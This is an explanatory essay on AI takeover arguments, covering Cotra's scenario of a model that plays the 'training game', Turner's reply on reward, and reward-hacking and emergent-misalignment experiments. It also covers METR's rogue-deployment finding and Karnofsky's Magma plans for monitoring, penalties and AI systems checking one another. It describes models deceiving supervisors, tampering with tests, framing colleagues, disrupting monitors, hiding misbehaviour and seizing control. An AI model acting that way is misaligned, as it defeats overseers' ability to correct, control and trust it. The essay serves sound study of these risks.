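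Davidson's median of three years would leave a little time for this kind of learning. AI was also already speeding up AI research considerably by late 2026, without any single dramatic release. In that respect, events have been closer to Cotra's main view than to the story.

### Would training really produce such a model?

Some researchers think that a network can learn honesty more easily than it can learn to hold one set of beliefs and present another. Cotra replied that this might favor honesty if both kinds of model earned equal reward, but that the honest model would earn significantly less. Others suggested that Alex might learn that cheating is wrong while it is still too weak to get away with it, and keep that attitude afterwards. She answered that Alex would already have read a great deal about reinforcement learning before being trained that way, so its attitudes would not be as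 easy to shape as a young child's.

Both replies depend on the assumption that training will find the more rewarding strategy. Before changing her mind, Cotra wanted researchers to repeatedly predict the specific ways training falls short. For example, they might reward a model for approaching red objects and correctly predict that it would approach purple ones instead. This puts the burden of proof on the optimists, although her own claim is also a forecast about what training finds. A commenter complained that no realistic experiment seemed able to refute her. Cotra answered that most of the technical work needed to reduce the risk was empirical, but she thought the models of 2022 lacked the awareness and creativity needed for experiments on this question.

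In *Reward is not the optimization target*, alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) challenged the idea that a model like Cotra's Alex would mainly want reward. Turner argued that reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, and need not become a goal. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a reward button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the robot's habits of recognising and collecting rubbish. The robot may later learn what the button does, but it has never earned reward by thinking about the button. If it cares about tidiness, it even has a reason not to press the button, because doing so would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons.

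Christiano replied that a model which does whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, so training should gradually favour reward-seeking. Turner's argument also left two gaps that matter for Alex. He had not analysed models that begin as language models, and he allowed that training on a broad mix of tasks might strengthen reward-seeking, because it helps with all of them. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models know about reward before reinforcement learning starts, but he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously.

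Cotra's conclusion could hold even if Turner is right, because she argued that an Alex with other motives would also seize control. Turner's essay quotes his collaborator Quintin Pope, who similarly remarked that an AI would probably want control of the button, if only to stop anyone from changing its values. But in that case the argument depends on Alex having long-term ambitions that conflict with human control, and the origin of those ambitions is harder to explain.

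Alex might instead want to help people. Cotra accepted that training would favour this motive early on, before Alex understood its situation. Later, however, a benevolent Alex would have to play the training game as well as any other Alex, or training would weaken its benevolence. Magma would therefore see the same behaviour whether or not Alex wanted to help people. This is a good reason not to infer kind motives from good behaviour in the laboratory, but it does not show that unkind motives are more likely. Cotra argued that they are more likely because training could equally well produce a large number of other motives. However, a model that has learned from human writing may not be equally likely to acquire all of them.

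Alex might also have moral limits, as most ambitious people do. Cotra replied that people would not need to be psychopaths to rebel against a group that controlled them almost completely and did not share their values. This comparison assumes that Alex would object to such control the way people would, which is part of what she needs to show.

### What experiments have found

Researchers can now test parts of Cotra's argument. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned "reward hacking" in its own coding environments went on to misbehave in unrelated tests. A model reward-hacks when it exploits a flaw in the scoring, for instance by tampering with the tests that check its program. Golechha, Black and Bloom repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with models that anyone can download, and reported the results in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward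 Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

The researchers trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three deliberate loopholes in the scoring. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. All four models learned to use them anyway in most runs. In another version, the researchers first trained the models on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents that described the loopholes, and then gave no hints. Both Olmo models learned to use the loopholes, but the GPT-OSS models did not. For comparison, the researchers ran the same training with the loopholes closed.

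They then gave the models six tests of wider misbehaviour. These are the rates for the Olmo models trained on the documents, with two runs of each:

| Model and run | Average of six tests | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

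The increase over the comparison runs was significant for the larger Olmo model, but less clear for the smaller one, whose comparison run had also drifted towards misbehaviour. Much of the effect comes from one test, about framing a colleague. Without it, the average for the worst run falls from 12.8% to about 2.4%. The invented documents also made two of the four models worse before any reinforcement learning. Golechha and colleagues concluded that the cheating was consistent but the wider misbehaviour was not.

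The models that cheated against explicit instructions did, on a small scale, what Cotra predicted, since training taught them to depart from a stated intention when doing so earned a higher score. But the researchers had told them about the loopholes, whereas Alex finds its own. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reported a related result for a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family. As the model learned to cheat on programming tests during reinforcement learning, it also became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model that rarely cheated became less deceptive.

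Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested whether ordinary safety training removes misbehaviour that has spread beyond the task the model was trained on. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code rather than to reward hack. This training also makes the model give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no malicious answers to the standard questions. When the researchers asked it to format its answers like a piece of Python code, which resembled the insecure-code training, 0.41% of its answers were malicious. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers.

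Mixing the good and bad examples together hid much more of the malicious behavior. When 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were malicious, but with the code format the figure was 25%. A company that ran only the standard questions would have thought this model was fine.

This is partly what Cotra feared, because training removed the misbehaviour that the usual tests could detect but left some behind. But the mechanism looks different. Alex behaves well because it has worked out that people are watching, whereas these models respond to superficial features of a question, and Dubiński and colleagues did not show that the models were planning anything. After the 10,000 examples, very little misbehaviour remained even with the code format, so an optimist can fairly cite the experiment as a success for ordinary training.

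Cotra had predicted this kind of disagreement. Researchers will find fewer and fewer problems if safety training works, but also if models learn to recognise tests and behave well in them. Nobody can safely give a model a real chance to overthrow humanity, and a capable model might recognise a fake one. Christiano suggested that such a model could wait until someone factored an extremely large number, which would be too expensive to do just for a test. Cotra feared that a takeover attempt might be only months away by the time the evidence was uncontroversial.

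She has since moved to METR, where she and Hjalmar Wijk led a study of what AI agents inside the companies that build them could do without being caught, as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours reported in *Landmark new METR report*. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), these agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is more direct evidence than anything available in 2022, but it doesn't settle the argument, because a minimal rogue deployment is much less than a takeover and METR calls the agents' ability and motive only plausible.

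In an October 2025 interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin credited Cotra with having foreseen that models might flatter people instead of giving them accurate information. Flattery fits her account of the training game, although a model can also learn to flatter without any strategy if evaluators approve of it. Cotra said that AI might soon automate AI research and dramatically accelerate progress. She wanted better early warning, more openness from AI companies, and a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems that AI creates. That plan resembles the exception she allowed in 2022, when she considered using capable models to supervise more capable ones. It requires a period when AI is good enough to help but not yet too powerful to control.

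## What did Holden Karnofsky think a leading company should do if transformative AI were near?

In a series of posts that began in 2022, Karnofsky borrowed Cotra's fictional company, Magma, and considered what it could do to avoid the AI takeover at the end of her story. He called his method "nearcasting", which meant answering strategic questions on the assumption that transformative AI arrives in a world much like today's. He adapted the name from "nowcasting", as when the polling site FiveThirtyEight estimated who would win an election if people voted that day.

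Without assuming an arrival date, Karnofsky could recommend little, because his caution and competition frames often gave opposite advice. With a fixed scenario, people can at least work out what they would do in that case and then ask how other futures differ. He also thought preparation is most useful if AI arrives early, since people will then have the least time to think. Repeating the exercise every few years could also show how the advice changed, a kind of feedback that is rare in this field.

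The main weakness of the nearcast is that the world may change before the AI arrives. Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight. If the world were still fairly ordinary a year before transformative AI, the transition would also have to be very abrupt, and he thought the real one would be less abrupt. He kept the assumption because one momentous decision is easier to think through than a company's twentieth decision that year about whether to release a slightly more dangerous model. Companies in a gradual transition would mostly face these smaller, repeated decisions, so they would have to adapt his advice.

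### Magma's dilemma

In Karnofsky's August 2022 post on alignment, the hypothetical company Magma has good reason to think that it can build transformative AI within a year by training on human feedback. It also has six months to two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy something similar. It might have this time because it is far ahead, or because its closest competitors are similarly cautious.

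If Magma deploys its AI, the AI may have unintended aims and seize control. Karnofsky called this "action risk". If Magma holds back, a less careful developer may deploy a dangerous system instead, which is "inaction risk". He concluded that Magma should try to build AI that is safe enough to use, and then use it to make other people's AI less dangerous.

He suggested several ways of doing this. Safe AI could find and fix security holes across the economy, so that a dangerous system would have fewer to exploit. It could speed up alignment research, and Magma could share the results with competitors. It could also advise on treaties or help a government detect companies that break the rules, though Karnofsky acknowledged that giving anyone such powerful enforcement tools is itself dangerous. These measures would not have to work forever, because each success might give Magma time to build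 a better system that is still safe, and Magma could repeat this process many times.

### What Magma should train for

Karnofsky listed four properties that would make an AI safer to use:

- **Value-alignment:** the AI pursues what people would want it to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and why.
- **Honesty:** it gives non-deceptive answers to fairly straightforward questions.
- **Corrigibility:** it lets people change it or shut it down.
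- **Legibility:** it helps people follow its reasoning. An AI that designs a much cheaper solar panel would explain why the design works, and not just hand over a blueprint that nobody understands.

Value-alignment would reduce the risk most, but Karnofsky did not know how to train for it. Honesty looked slightly easier and could be nearly as useful. If Magma could trust the answer to "will people be safe and free from manipulation if we follow your plan?", it could rule out many routes to a takeover. But an AI that is playing the training game will *appear* to have all four properties. Karnofsky recommended training for them anyway, and using other measures to make it more likely that an AI that appears to have them really does.

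### The measures

Magma's most basic task is to make its rewards accurate, so that the AI does not benefit from cheating. It can examine the AI's work more closely and give larger penalties for the kinds of cheating that are hardest to detect. Karnofsky hoped that even a small increase in the chance of getting caught would make deception much less worthwhile.

Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland, who wrote a detailed response to the post, were not convinced. If successful cheating earns one point more than honest work and supervisors catch half of it, a penalty of just over one point deters it. If they think they catch half but really catch 5%, the penalty has to exceed 19 points. And if they wrongly punish one honest action in twenty, an honest AI facing a 19-point penalty loses almost a point per action on average, so it may learn to do nothing useful. Large penalties therefore work only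 if supervisors are already good at telling honest work from cheating.

Accurate rewards would not settle how an AI behaves in unfamiliar situations. Once deployed, it may have chances to take power that it never had in training. Magma can search for inputs that imitate such chances and penalise the AI for taking them. At best, the AI would learn to avoid taking power altogether, or would never be confident that a chance was real. Karnofsky was very unsure how well this would work.

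He also wanted strong security throughout training and a serious effort to measure the danger. Magma might take a piece of AI-written code that had already passed its checks and examine it with a hundred times the usual effort. It might re-examine old training records with tools developed since. A dedicated team could keep a running estimate of the chance of catastrophe. If an audit found deception, Magma should conclude that its methods are failing, look for better ones and warn other developers, rather than just punish the AI and carry on, as the company does in Cotra's story.

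If researchers could read a model's internal states, they would not have to judge it by behaviour alone. But a model that loses reward for suspicious thoughts might learn to hide them. Siegmann and Lifland proposed using one tool to read the model's internal states during training and holding back a very different one to check whether the model has merely learned to pass the first tool's checks.

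Magma could also deliberately limit its systems, for instance by giving them a narrow range of skills, or by rewarding them when people approve each step of a plan rather than when the plan succeeds. Lifland doubted that step-by-step approval would produce very capable AI, because much skill consists of intuitions that nobody can break into steps. As an example, he said that a million mediocre chess players could not together beat one grandmaster.

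Finally, Magma could have different AI systems check one another's work. The systems might notice deception that people would miss, and the amount of checking could grow as the systems became more capable. Karnofsky considered this central to the plan, but he did not know how likely the systems were to collude against their supervisors.

*Response to Holden's alignment plan* objected that these tools are too similar to the ones people have used to build institutions, and that few human institutions have reduced existential risk. Audits and checks and balances have a mixed record. But Magma can run the same model through a test thousands of times and may one day be able to read its internal states, neither of which an auditor can do with an employee. The objection is a good reason to expect failures, but it doesn't show that the measures would achieve nothing.

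### When supervisors fall behind

The plan works only while supervisors stay fairly close in ability to the systems they supervise. People can use trusted AI systems to help them supervise. But if a new model is far more capable than all of them together, it will have many opportunities to deceive them, and training will reward it for doing so. Karnofsky thought none of his measures could make up for starting with such a gap, unless models turned out not to play the training game.

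Karnofsky suspected that much of the disagreement about AI risk comes from different expectations about how suddenly AI will improve. The people most confident of disaster tend to imagine a sudden leap from limited AI to extraordinarily capable AI. Many optimists imagine that developers will build AI slightly more capable than people, make sure it is safe, and use it to supervise the next, slightly more capable AI.

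Optimists argue that Magma could avoid a sudden leap in capability even if a discovery made one possible. If a new method could take its AI from below human level to far above it overnight, Magma could run the method with much less compute and get a system only slightly better than the ones it already trusts. Karnofsky found this plausible and did not know what the counter-argument was.

There are at least two difficulties. If an important ability appears abruptly at a certain scale, there may be no system that is strong enough to help but weak enough to supervise. A smaller model trained by the same method might also have the same unwanted aims as the larger one, which would make it a poor supervisor.

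Even if suitable systems exist, Magma needs time to study each of them. Davidson's simulation had a median gap of 3.3 orders of magnitude in effective compute and a median takeoff of 2.9 years, or roughly ten months per tenfold increase. He also thought that software efficiency might double within a month of AGI. At that pace, a tenfold increase would take just over three months, and the next might take less. Nobody knows whether a tenfold increase is a safe step. But the reply does show that Magma could still build more capable systems in small steps after a discovery that makes a large jump possible. The harder problem is whether Magma, and everyone else with the same discovery, would pause long enough at each step.

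### The odds

Karnofsky had little sympathy for estimates that put the chance of AI takeover in this scenario below 10% or above 90%. He thought that several unknowns, such as whether models naturally play the training game and whether AI systems can reliably check each other, could each make the outlook much better or much worse.

Siegmann thought Magma had a 56% chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe from AI, and Lifland thought 25%. They expected that a few months of full-time thought might move her estimate to anywhere from 42% to 78%, and his to anywhere from 10% to 50%. Part of the difference comes from what they thought Magma had to achieve. Siegmann assumed for simplicity that AI which does what its operators intend would be enough. Lifland was more than 95% confident that Magma would eventually need AI that shared human values well enough to be trusted with the whole future,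 which is much harder to achieve.

They also estimated how much extra effort would help by imagining that half of the people working on AI risk, weighted by talent, disappeared. Lifland thought this would reduce the chance of success by 3% of its value, from 25% to just over 24%. Siegmann put the reduction at 0.4%. They expected doubling the effort to make a similarly small difference.

Karnofsky had concluded that taking the risk more seriously would probably reduce it. Both views could be right, because the number of researchers differs from Magma's willingness to wait. He thought Magma's time and effort would matter a lot, partly because some precautions, such as building a secure operating system, take a long time however many AI workers are available.

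### After the first safe system

Even if Magma's AI is safe, others could still build dangerous ones. Karnofsky used the term "deployment problem" for the question of what Magma should then do with its AI and when to deploy it. He discussed it in a separate nearcast that also involved an imaginary international agency. Siegmann and Lifland would have put more weight on cooperation. Because luck plays a part in alignment, the company that invests most in safety may not end up with the safest AI, so they suggested that leading companies agree to deploy the safest system regardless of who built it.

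In *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky argued that humanity has a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the field of AI safety hardly grows. He suggested that safe AI of roughly human ability might find a cheap alignment method that everyone adopts, produce a demonstration of danger convincing enough for governments to impose standards and monitoring, or become so good at repairing security holes that developers could contain even very capable systems. Any one of these could be enough, so alignment research would not need to keep pace with AI's abilities indefinitely.

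Karnofsky took Davidson's work to imply that only months might separate roughly human-level AI from far more capable AI, but he thought human-level systems could do a lot of work in those months. He also distinguished between a feedback loop that mostly adds AI workers and one that mostly makes each worker smarter. A million more workers of the same ability would be easier to supervise than a few whose ability far exceeded everyone else's. World output might grow equally fast in either case, so measures of economic takeoff would not show the difference.

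One of his reasons for optimism has weakened. In 2023 the most capable models had extensive pretraining on human text and "tiny amounts of reinforcement learning", so they had few chances to learn that deception is rewarded. He guessed that this would get worse. By September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for safety documentation before a company continues *any* frontier reinforcement learning run.

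### How much time companies have taken

Karnofsky expected that a few high-profile accidents, short of an existential catastrophe, might make companies and regulators much more cautious. Something like this happened at OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited both a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early evidence that a forthcoming model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

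Several precautions in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, resemble Karnofsky's. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment. A model must pass one review before staff can use it and another before release. OpenAI also wants "safety cases", structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It calls them an aspiration and does not yet expect them to be as rigorous as the ones in those industries.

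The time available looks much shorter than Karnofsky assumed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. (Karnofsky, who wrote the nearcasts while at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, Dario's sister Daniela Amodei.) *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling this very substantial, because the leading American companies are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead their Chinese rivals by more than a year. Six weeks is less than a quarter of the six months that Karnofsky gave Magma at minimum. A company in Anthropic's position could take that long only if its American rivals were similarly cautious.

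The delay may also postpone dangerous capabilities by less than its own length, because Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated the median effect at only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated it.

Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily. A waiting period targets the feedback loop directly, and Lifland expected it to do more than the six-week delay if companies maintained it throughout takeoff. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence.

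| Median delay to | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days' wait) |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days (60 days' wait) |

Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep using their best existing model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei argued in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. On these estimates, his proposed wait would add about four months, unless regulators lengthened it considerably.

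Lifland believes even two years would be too little. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far more than America's lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He therefore wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Karnofsky's inaction risk is a similar concern, but about a careless company instead of a foreign government.
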